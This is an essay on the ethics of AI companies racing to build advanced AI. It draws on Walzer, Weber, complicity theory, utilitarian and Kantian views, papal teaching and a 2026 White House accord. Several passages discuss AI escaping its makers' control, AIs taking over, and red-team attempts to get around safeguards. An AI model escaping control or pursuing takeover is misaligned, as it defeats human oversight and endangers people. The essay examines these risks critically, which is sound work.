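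Amodei himself has given reasons for doubt. According to Quartz, his January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", argues that the prize is so tempting that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down, which would include Anthropic.

Anthropic's record supports both views. In a post also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making commitments it could not escape. It had always kept the right to release itself from its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, and it used that right in 2026. But that November it delayed its next model without any incident forcing it to. An outsider could reasonably expect Anthropic to stay more careful than most of its rivals and still doubt that it would stay as careful as it planned.

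### Every company thinks it is the careful one

Distrust of existing AI developers has repeatedly led people to found new ones. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control the most powerful AI. People who had lost confidence in OpenAI left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, started xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative.

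Founders who each think they will probably win cannot all be right, because at most one company can have a better than even chance. Suppose five equally matched companies are racing, so that each has a 20% chance. If the fifth has a 6% risk when it wins, and the other four would have had a 10% risk without it, its entry lowers the overall risk only if it raises theirs by less than one percentage point. Founders also tend to overestimate their chances. If entering raises the other companies' risk from 10% to 14%, a founder who expects a 60% chance of winning but really has a 40% chance will think that entering lowers the overall risk by 0.8 points, when it raises the risk by 0.8 points.

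The calculation also assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. If the careful company builds its system first and the rival builds one a few months later, the world faces both risks. With risks of 6% and 14%, the chance of at least one disaster is about 19%, almost twice the chance if the rival had built alone. Amodei replies that well-built AI may be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. But even if the careful company were certain to be first, its system would have to cut the rival's risk from 14% to about 4% for the world to be as safe as if the company had never entered the race.

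Errors like these are hard to notice from inside a company. Saunders warns in *Principles for the AGI Race* that choosing the action with the best expected consequences doesn't account for the ways your picture of the world is wrong or your thinking is corrupt. He recommends relying on principles instead, and gives the Manhattan Project as an example of work backed by plausible arguments of this kind. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany would not, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else stayed.

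### Keeping AI from authoritarian states

In his essays, Amodei also makes an argument that really is about getting there first. He thinks that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and gives this as one reason against stopping AI development. Here he mainly fears what a dictatorship might do with AI that works as intended, a danger that an estimate of accident risk leaves out. Anyone who adds it to the calculation has to decide how bad a lasting tyranny would be compared with a disaster that kills millions.

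But the argument only gives democracies a reason to keep at least one capable developer ahead of China's, which is no reason for Anthropic to beat OpenAI. If the American companies are six to twelve months ahead of their Chinese competitors, they could use some of that time for safety, but racing each other makes this harder. Mowshowitz credits Amodei with recognising that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Fast progress in America can also help China, as DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests.

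*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* calls it childish to think that the good guys must win an arms race against the autocrats, and criticises Amodei for ignoring the United Nations. In *Counterfeit righteousness*, Kampmark (2026) argues that a small elite has controlled AI development in democracies and dictatorships alike, so all countries should help to set the limits. Kampmark's argument overlooks the courts, elections and newspapers that can restrain a company in a democracy. But most of the people at risk live outside the United States and China, and American elections don't protect them.

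### Should we rule such plans out in principle?

Suppose the careful company has a 60% chance of winning, and its entry lowers the risk of disaster from 10% to 9.2%. Everyone is slightly safer, but the company's own system accounts for 3.6 of the 9.2 percentage points, and the people it endangers never agreed to this. Someone who thinks causing a disaster is twice as bad as failing to prevent one would reject the plan even if the company were certain to win, because the 6% risk from its system would count as 12%, which is more than the 10% risk if it stayed out.

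People who work on AI risk argued about this online in 2025. One side held that building a machine that might kill everyone is simply wrong, as murder is wrong. By this reasoning, if you learn that several people plan to murder Bob, you still may not make your own attempt, even if it is slightly less likely to succeed. The same side argued that people should follow such rules because they are bad at predicting the consequences of breaking them, and that high stakes make the rules more important.

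The other side replied that ordinary morality has exceptions. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. Many people who hate nuclear weapons do not think one country should give them up while its enemies keep theirs. One developer's refusal may also leave everyone in nearly as much danger as before, unlike a refusal to murder Bob, which normally leaves him alive. The defender agreed that a company would be highly reckless to carry on if it were the only one that could cause the disaster, because stopping would then remove the danger.

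The critic pointed out that surgeons need their patients' consent, and suggested a condition under which building might be only morally murky. The company would have to tell the public loudly that what it was building could destroy the world, and lobby hard for the government to shut down the whole industry, itself included. The defender took this to mean that they disagreed only about which reasons were good enough. Another participant said the condition was more like a request for consent, because a company that asks to be stopped gives society a real chance to refuse.

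The bystanders' consent is a better test than the company's confidence in its own calculation. If the company's taking part lowers everyone's risk and nothing better is available, it is hard to see how they could reasonably object. But an agreement that nobody builds yet could be much better for them than a risk of either 9.2% or 10%. A company that says "better us than them" should therefore do what it can to make such an agreement possible. Amodei does not fully meet the critic's condition, since he considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but he asks for laws that would slow his own company along with the rest.

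### Dirty hands

Even if taking part is the best choice available, a company may still do wrong by taking part. Michael Walzer (1973) calls this the problem of dirty hands in *Political Action*. In his best-known example, a new leader who campaigned against torture arrives in a city where rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings. The bombs will go off within a day, and a captured rebel probably knows where they are. The leader has him tortured. Walzer thinks this may be the right thing to do, but that the leader has still committed a moral crime.

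This is neither a justification nor an excuse, because Walzer's leader did what he ought to have done and is guilty anyway.

Utilitarians argue that someone who chose the best available act has nothing to be guilty of. They accept that feeling guilty may still be useful, because it keeps people from breaking good rules too readily. Walzer replies that guilt restrains only people who believe they really are guilty. A leader who is convinced that his guilt is just a useful habit will soon stop feeling it, and he will also lose the hesitation that was supposed to protect everybody else.

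Walzer gives the example of a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he killed the prisoner. He sees nothing wrong with this if the execution is just. But if a soldier who thinks the prisoner is innocent takes comfort from the blanks, his belief was not serious. Staff at a large AI company can take similar comfort, because hardly anyone can tell whose work made a model dangerous.

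Walzer also asks who sets the penalty. He distrusts leaders who do terrible things with a heavy heart and expect their suffering to count as punishment, because they decide for themselves how much to suffer. Amodei calls whether to work on AI at all a "haunting" question, but by Walzer's standard, others should set the penalty. Amodei accepts that companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A company that considered its own part in the race a lesser evil could go further and agree to pay for any serious damage its models cause, even if it had taken reasonable care.

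Walzer's examples concern politicians, who act in other people's name and chose a career in which they would face such decisions. He thinks the rest of us probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things. If so, someone who could found a careful AI company but declines has not failed in a duty, even if the result is Plato's penalty of being ruled by someone worse.

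Walzer later developed the idea into a "supreme emergency" in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* recounts. His example was Britain's bombing of German cities while a Nazi victory seemed close. He did not think the same defence covered the bombing that continued after that danger had passed. A company that defends its conduct by citing the threat from authoritarian states would need to show that those states are similarly close to winning, which is difficult while its own country is ahead.

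### Conviction and responsibility

Walzer was partly answering *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber published in 1919. Weber distinguishes two ways of acting ethically. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction does what is right and leaves the results to God, or blames them on the world's stupidity. Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results of their actions. Such a person allows for people's ordinary failings and does not assume that others will behave well.

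Amodei's case for Anthropic follows an ethic of responsibility. He assumes that others will build AI badly and asks what would make things go better. George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example, is closer to an ethic of conviction. He objects to working on chemical weapons even if a more eager chemist would take the job.

But responsibility does not automatically favour taking part. A founder who allows for ordinary human failings must expect rivals to copy her speed before they copy her safeguards, and her own staff to cut corners when their lead is small. Weber also warned that a leader depends on followers who want rewards, and so does not fully control what he achieves. An AI company's founders similarly depend on investors and on employees with shares. Weber also scorned revolutionaries who blamed others for the consequences of their own actions, and a company that blames its rivals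 for its own haste does the same thing.

Weber did not think responsible people could justify everything by its results. He admired the mature person who takes consequences seriously and still, at some point, says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Walzer complains that Weber never explains where that point is. A careful company can at least try to settle where it is in advance, by naming the risks it would refuse to take even if a worse company would then win.

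### Complicity

A company that joins a race also contributes to what its rivals do. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it. In the example, the careful company is fully responsible for the risk from its own system and complicit in the extra risk its rival takes because it entered. If the careful company loses 40% of the time and its entry adds four percentage points to the rival's risk, it is complicit in 1.6 percentage points of extra risk.

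Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, wrote a book with the philosopher Robert Goodin that grew out of decisions made in war zones. A young soldier once asked her whether he should use a condom when committing rape. She said yes, and wondered afterwards whether this had made her complicit. The book also discusses the aid organisations that fed Rwandan refugees in 1994 in camps controlled by people who had carried out the genocide. Lepora and Goodin conclude that contributing to a wrong is still wrong in itself, but may be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good.

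*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* also gives a formula for how much blame a contributor deserves. It multiplies three things: how bad the main wrong is, how much the person contributed, and how responsible she was for contributing. It then adds a second amount for sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, which also depends on her responsibility. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal but deserves no blame, because her responsibility is zero. A careful AI company does not share its rival's recklessness, so the second amount is zero. The first amount is not zero, because the company entered the competition freely and knew what its entry might do.

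Hugo Slim's review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, notes that some readers will find this approach too permissive. But under this approach, people should recognise that they have "a case to answer" before they are too deeply involved to leave. This advice fits AI companies, because each funding round makes it harder for them to withdraw. The comparison with aid workers is limited, though, because aid workers did not create the camps or stand to make a fortune from them, and many refugees would have died without their help.

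### Is pacing hypocritical?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after working on training models there and at OpenAI for more than three years. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Kampmark calls it counterfeit righteousness when a company helps create a danger and then presents itself as the voice of restraint. Kampmark also suspects that the resignation and the essay were coordinated.

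Kampmark's article does not establish coordination, and hypocrisy would not make the proposal wrong. A heavy smoker can be right that smoking kills. Asking for a rule that binds everyone while declining to follow it alone is also not necessarily hypocritical. For example, a rich person may campaign for higher taxes without sending the government extra money.

The charge is more serious if a company opposes the rules it claims to want. Part of the case for Anthropic is that a leading developer can win better regulation. But in June 2025, when New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticised its broad definitions and warned that its fines could threaten smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, answered that it applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. In February 2026 Anthropic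 cited the Act as a sign that voluntary standards like its own had influenced policy.

Clark had objected to particular provisions, not to regulation in general, and companies often know better than legislators which definitions will cause problems. But anyone who cites Anthropic's political influence as a reason for it to race should also take into account the times it used that influence against a bill that would have bound it.

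## Which moral traditions do AI developers appeal to, and does the choice matter?

A company that joins the AI race because it expects that joining will make the world safer is reasoning as a consequentialist would, at least about that decision. Many people who work on AI safety reason this way about most things. In September 2026 a prominent safety researcher accused some of them of holding a moral theory that could lead them to gamble with everyone else's lives.

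### Happy machines

In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that utilitarians at AI companies might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of happy AIs. If AIs can feel, a utilitarian counts their happiness as much as ours, and computers might one day produce far more happiness than human bodies can from the same energy and materials. The greatest total well-being might then come from a universe full of blissful AIs, with few or no humans.

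Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, cites the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Their paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) compares giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to digital minds, and giving 99.99% to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian would find the split almost as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might like it nearly as much as keeping everything, since 0.01% of a vastly larger economy could make them all rich.

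Hendrycks concedes that utilitarians in the companies may want something like this split, and that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. But he doubts that anyone could control the outcome so precisely. Suppose keeping humans in charge would certainly produce 1 unit of well-being, while handing control to AIs has a 50% chance of producing 1,000 units and a 50% chance of killing everyone and producing none. Someone who maximises expected well-being would take the gamble, because it is worth 500 units on average. Hendrycks imagines a case in which voters decide to keep AIs under human control, but utilitarian employees think this is a terrible waste and release AIs that can take over.

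Hendrycks offers little evidence that anyone would do this. He quotes an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior to us, but that is one person's impression. Two of the writers he quotes have worked at Forethought, a think tank, not at a company that could release such a model. One of them, Tom Davidson, was comparing rule by AIs with rule by a single human dictator, as Hendrycks acknowledges.

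Hendrycks also points to personal ties between Anthropic and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Dario Amodei once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who leads the team that shapes Claude's personality, was married to William MacAskill, another of the movement's founders. These ties suggest where some ideas at Anthropic came from, but they don't show what anyone there would do if human survival conflicted with the happiness of AIs.

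According to VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk’s xAI*, Hendrycks became an adviser to xAI in 2023, when his centre received over 90% of its funding through Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism. These ties do not refute his argument either.

### What utilitarians reply

Effective altruists discussed the article in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a thread on the movement's forum. The person who started it rejected Hendrycks's conclusions but thought he had described the movement's assumptions fairly. Others replied that effective altruists worry about extinction almost obsessively. They added that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control, because AIs may be unable to feel anything or may suffer. A superintelligent AI that escaped its makers' control would pursue whatever goals it had, which might not include anybody's happiness. So even someone who wanted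 a universe of happy AIs would first have to learn to build AIs safely.

Bostrom gave utilitarians a strong reason for patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The future could contain so many good lives that he thought lowering the risk of losing it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On that calculation, utilitarians should be among the people least willing to hurry because a rival is close behind.

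But Bostrom's figure rests on the assumption that a disaster would leave almost nothing of value. If the AIs that replaced us went on to live wonderful lives, a utilitarian would consider the loss much smaller. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether such AIs would be conscious and happy, which nobody knows. A utilitarian who admits this has good reason to wait and find out. Hendrycks should fear someone who is already sure that they would be, and who thinks the chance to hand over control will soon disappear.

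One participant in the thread complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality is wrong because he dislikes its conclusions, which slave owners would have disliked too. Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, a theory that weights your concern for others by how closely they are connected to you, so that parents may care more about their own child than about a stranger's. According to another participant, the theory's founding paper gives the family dog about 75% as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined.

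Eigenism may protect humanity from replacement by machines, but it suits an AI race badly because it lets developers give less weight to strangers' claims. Most of the people a reckless developer endangers are strangers to it, and many live in other countries.

### Effective altruism and the industry's money

Williams (2026) makes a second complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that effective altruism's links with AI companies are now too strong, that the movement is too willing to let AI take over from people, and that humanists should lead instead.

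Some of that closeness is financial. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered whether owning shares in Anthropic might distort judgment about Claude's character. In the discussion of the post, someone who had helped colleagues plan their donations said that relatively early employees get a three-to-one match on up to half their shares. With that match, an employee who gives away $10 million in shares would bring charities $40 million. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that effective altruists' money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

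Suppose one of these charities evaluates AI companies and concludes that they should stop training new models for two years. If governments followed its advice, the shares that pay for its work might lose much of their value. Its staff could be honest and still take longer to reach that conclusion than people whose salaries came from elsewhere.

In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) argues that even honest philanthropy can go wrong, and that effective altruism relies on the assumptions of standard economics, which treats the economy as if it were free of ethical questions. Donors who think this way may ask how to do the most good within an AI race and forget to ask whether there should be one.

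The movement also has critics who think it is too hostile to AI. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration has attacked it for promoting AI "doom", and AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) mentions accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour. Others think the warnings are a way to sell AI. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

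That is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it does not answer Williams, because people can sincerely fear AI and still go easy on a company their friends run. MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* urges the movement to work on neglected problems, including the concentration of human power. Work on that problem would be a good test of the movement's independence, since frontier AI companies are among those who stand to gain such power.

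### The case for speed

Accelerationists want AI to develop as fast as possible. Their best-known text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. It lists ideas and institutions that Andreessen considered enemies, including "tech ethics", "social responsibility" and "trust and safety". But the manifesto is also full of moral claims, and the ethic Andreessen proposed is demanding. He wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was "a form of murder".

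Andreessen Horowitz later backed a political fund opposed to AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the fund started with more than $100 million from the firm, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and another investor. By October 2026 it had gone a quarter without a new donation, and groups that favour AI safety had become major funders.

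A few accelerationists think humanity should make way for its successors. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through rewards, as saying that "we should not resist succession". David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want this outcome, though he also mentioned other motives, including money and the belief that somebody else would build AI anyway. These accelerationists often argue that greater intelligence wins in the long run, as it has in evolution. Even if that forecast is right, it gives us no reason to help, just as the Athenians' correct prediction that they would defeat Melos gave nobody a reason to help them.

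The more serious argument is about people alive now. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that all of us will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, and thinks artificial general intelligence is the only plausible way to prevent those deaths. He would therefore accept even a substantial risk of extinction if the alternative were to stop AI entirely. He believes most people alive today would make the same choice.

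Decker's argument about death weakens his own conclusion. He holds that death does not matter to the dead, and that extinction merely brings forward deaths that would happen anyway. A plane crash also brings forward its passengers' deaths, yet we still ground unsafe planes. It is hard to see why saving people from death should be worth such a gamble unless dying decades early is a great loss, in which case extinction is a great loss too.

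Decker's argument against a permanent halt gives little support for haste. Roughly 60 million of the world's 8 billion or so people die each year. Suppose AI would end all death on the day it arrived, which is the assumption most favorable to his argument. A year's delay would then mean the deaths of 0.75% of the people now alive, so the delay would be worthwhile for them if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A five-week delay would need to cut the risk by only about 0.07 points. Decker agrees that some safety work is worthwhile even for selfish people, and his own premises could justify quite a lot of it.

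He also argues that anyone who objects in principle to endangering others should object to driving, since drivers risk killing pedestrians. Once we argue about how large a risk is acceptable, he says, we have become consequentialists. But a Kantian can think the size of a risk matters and still ask who benefits from it and whether the people exposed to it could refuse.

### Good character, in people and in models

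The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks that fixed rules and calculations work badly for new technology, because nobody can foresee what it will do to us. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she argues that we need people with the character to respond well to surprises. Drawing on Aristotle, Confucius and Buddhist thinkers, she describes twelve virtues for a technological age: honesty, self-control, humility, justice, courage, empathy, care, civility, flexibility, perspective, magnanimity and practical wisdom. Some have a special meaning, such as humility, which includes a realistic sense of how little engineers can know about, or control, what they build.

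Vallor argues that people acquire virtues as they acquire skills, by practising them with others who are good at them. A hurried release therefore also harms later releases, because testers who watch managers overrule them to meet a launch date learn to raise fewer concerns and become less careful.

Anthropic uses the language of virtue to describe its model, Claude. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which it uses in training, describing the character it wants Claude to have. Anthropic writes there that it hopes Claude will be good and wise, and that it generally prefers cultivating sound judgment to imposing rules. The constitution also sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

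Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and practical judgment, which is much closer to Aristotle than to utilitarianism. It also sets absolute limits, which a strict utilitarian would reject because in some imaginable case breaking one would save more lives. *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (Orlowski, 2026) calls the constitution an "ultra-utilitarian" product of effective altruism. Some of the constitution's authors do have ties to the movement, and Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that Claude's welfare matters, but these facts don't make the document utilitarian.

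Anthropic has also consulted religious, philosophical and humanist thinkers about what it means for an AI to be good. It asked them, among other things, how character can become resilient under pressure, a question that also applies to a company facing close competition.

A company can write good values for its model without acting on them itself. Anthropic can train Claude never to mislead a customer, but that training does not affect when the board decides to release Claude. Claude's constitution forbids it to create false impressions, even with technically true statements. Anthropic's old promise to pause, which had exceptions in the footnotes, fell short of a similar standard.

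Anthropic also writes in the constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and "less commercial pressure", and that competition shapes how it treats both Claude and the world. It still accepts full responsibility for its actions. Few companies have come closer to giving up competition as an excuse. But the admission was easy to publish, so its value depends on what Anthropic does the next time a rival is about to overtake it.

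### What popes have taught about competition

In May 2026 the Catholic Church issued Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Massaro (2026), in *A.I. and the human person*, finds its judgments about AI's promise and risks measured. Bazela (2026), in *From Rerum Novarum to Magnifica Humanitas*, reads it as a warning against technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a fixed course whatever people decide. Anyone who says that AI is coming and that the only open question is who will build it holds a version of that belief.

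Decker notes that the pope did not forbid artificial general intelligence and says he knows of no religious authority who has called for stopping it. But some religious figures have gone further than the encyclical. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

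Leo XIV dated his letter to the anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on factory workers. He had told his cardinals in 2025 that he took his name chiefly because of it. Leo XIII complained that employers had left workers exposed to "the greed of unchecked competition". He also denied that a wage is fair just because a worker agreed to it. A worker who accepts harsh terms because no employer offers better ones, he wrote, is a victim of force and injustice. A factory owner therefore could not defend low wages by pointing out that his rivals paid no more.

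Later popes held the same view without condemning markets. Pius XI wrote in 1931 that competition is useful within limits but cannot govern economic life. In 1991 John Paul II accepted profit as a sign that a business is working well, but added that a firm can have healthy accounts while it humiliates the people who work for it. This resembles Heath's view that the moral permissions of competition depend on its benefits to others, but the popes start from the dignity of each person rather than the efficiency of markets. An AI developer who accepted their teaching could seek profit and try to beat its rivals, but could not let their conduct determine what it owes to the people it endangers.

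### Philosophers on the payroll

The Economist and The Atlantic both reported in June 2026 that AI companies were hiring philosophers. In Netopia's *Philosophy Alibi* (2026), a former philosophy student describes being delighted by the news for about two weeks before concluding that the companies had taken the philosophers hostage. A company accused of enabling mass surveillance can now point to its philosophers in response. In *Technologists & Ethicists*, Anderson is equally suspicious of ethics panels. He thinks that politicians who use them to reassure the public mostly have faith in an expertise they do not understand.

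Philosophers do influence the models. Askell's work on Claude's constitution affects how the model answers millions of people. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind tested an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought people would choose fair principles if they did not know their own place in society. In five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group harvest trees in a game. Those who did not know whether they would start in a rich or poor spot more often wanted the assistant to help whoever was worst off.

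Companies have published much less about whether a philosopher can delay a launch. Without that power, philosophers may achieve as little as the sincere reviewers Frimpong described. Their role would be more convincing if they saw test results before a release, could object to the board in writing, and received a written answer that outsiders could eventually read.

Knowing moral theory may not change a person's behaviour much. In a survey of American professors that Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published in 2014, about 60% of ethicists rated eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much below the 45% of professors outside philosophy who said the same.

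### Six weeks or one?

Anderson has a more basic doubt about moral philosophy. He calls ethics "a cacophony of conflicting voices", in which Kantians and consequentialists usually reach different conclusions. If he is right, a company could get any answer it wanted by hiring a philosopher whose school supports that answer.

Suppose a company has planned six weeks of safety tests for a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A rival announces that it will release a similar model in ten days. The company's automated tests take the first week. In the other five, outside experts would try to get around the safeguards, and staff would watch how the model behaves when it works alone on long tasks. Managers propose to release the model after the first week.

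If the last five weeks of tests would reveal nothing useful, the company should drop them whatever the rival does, since no moral theory requires useless tests. But if the managers would go back to six weeks should the rival postpone its launch, they evidently think the tests are worth doing and want to skip them for the sake of the company's position.

**A utilitarian** would estimate the consequences. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a serious flaw that only the last five weeks would reveal, that criminals who exploited it would cause 500 deaths, and that the model would save one life a week by helping doctors.

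| Effect of releasing five weeks early | Lives |
|---|---|
| Expected deaths from the flaw (2% of 500) | −10 |
| Deaths that criminals would cause with the rival's model anyway (70% of those 10) | +7 |
| Lives saved by helping doctors sooner | +5 |
| Lives that the rival's model would save anyway (80% of those 5) | −4 |
| Total | −2 |

On these figures, the company should finish the tests. Once the rival launches, criminals and doctors could both use its model, so an early release by the company would do less harm but also less good. People who argue that someone else would do it anyway tend to mention only the reduction in harm.

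Now a manager adds that an early release would raise the company's chance of winning the race by one percentage point, and that its victory would cut the risk of a disaster that kills a million people from 14% to 6%. That would save 800 lives on average, so the company should release the model tomorrow. A colleague replies that the early release would also make the rival hurry, adding 0.1 percentage points to the overall risk. That would cause 1,000 deaths on average, so the company should wait. Nobody can measure either effect, and each is large enough to outweigh everything in the table.

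The utilitarian R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that people should usually follow good general rules and leave calculating consequences for calmer moments, because under pressure they tend to skew the calculations in their own favour. A utilitarian who agreed with him would want the company to fix the length of its tests before it knew the rival's launch date, and then keep to that length.

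A Kantian would begin with what the company has told people. If customers believe it tests for six weeks, and it quietly tests for one, it relies on trust that could not survive if every developer did the same. Kant's example was a man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone in need did that, nobody would believe such promises.

The company could avoid this objection by announcing the shorter tests. Customers could then decide whether to buy, but people affected by a criminal attack on their hospital or water company would have no such choice. A Kantian would ask whether the company is treating them merely as a means to keeping its lead. The manager's figure of 800 lives would do little to persuade her, because she does not think a good enough total entitles anyone to use people this way. She would find it harder to say how small the risk must be before the company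 may impose it, because no developer can reduce it to zero.

**A virtue ethicist** would look at what the managers are afraid of. Aristotle thought that brave people fear the right things to the right degree, and a manager who fears a bad quarter more than an attack on a hospital does not. Humility, one of the virtues Vallor lists, also matters because the managers do not know what the skipped tests would have found. But virtue ethics is less helpful if someone proposes three weeks as a compromise, because two honest and sensible people could disagree about that and the theory has no calculation to settle it.

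A contract theorist who follows Scanlon would ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule that lets developers cut tests when a rival is about to release a model. She would compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. A shareholder could complain about losing money, and a customer about waiting five weeks for a model much like one the rival already sells. Someone who would die in a cyberattack has a far stronger complaint than either, however many shareholders there are.

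But contract theorists disagree about when to weigh these complaints. Before the release, nobody knows who would be harmed, and ten expected deaths among 8 billion people give each person a risk of one in 800 million, which is barely grounds for complaint. After an attack, 500 particular people are dead. A theorist who counts only the earlier risk may accept the rule, while one who counts only the eventual deaths may have to reject the rule and forbid driving too. So two followers of Scanlon could disagree about the shortened tests more sharply than one of them disagrees with a Kantian.

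Anderson therefore seems to exaggerate how much the theories conflict. A rival's launch date is not a sufficient reason to skip useful tests under any of the four, and all of them rule out hiding the change from customers, except perhaps in very unusual cases. Derek Parfit went further in *On What Matters* (2011), arguing that the best versions of Kantian, contract and consequentialist ethics converge. Many philosophers think he had to change the theories too much to make them agree.

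If a manager claims that winning the race will prevent a disaster, a utilitarian who believed the figures would have to release the model early, while a Kantian could believe them and still refuse. A board's moral theory therefore matters most when someone tells it that skipping the tests will save lives later.

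## What can make a moral commitment hold in a race?

Even a board that believes it should finish its safety tests may back down when a rival is about to launch. Committing in public beforehand can make it harder to back down. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia made such a commitment on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

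### Four steps and no penalty

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company promised to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release, and that stop it from breaking into other computer systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
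3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives everyone's reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They wrote that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time, but that they were committed to them either way, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

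The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also suggested that about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Five days later he announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

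The accord originally had no deadlines either. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committees have a softer target. The companies "will aim" to have them meet by January 31, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

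Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could also keep all four promises while developing AI as fast as it can, because the promises concern checking, not pace. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

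### What does a promise add?

The companies had a duty not to expose strangers to serious danger before they signed the accord, and they would still have it if they abandoned the accord. But a promise can make such a duty more definite. Before September, a company could say that it took care in its own way and needed no outside auditor. A signatory now owes people an outside auditor, even if it thinks its own staff could do the job just as well.

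A developer that makes a promise also invites people to rely on it. T. M. Scanlon argues that if you deliberately lead someone to count on you, knowing they want the assurance, you wrong them by letting them down without a good reason or their consent. Suppose a hospital buys a model partly because the developer has promised outside audits. If the developer never hires an auditor, the hospital has a complaint even if the model works perfectly.

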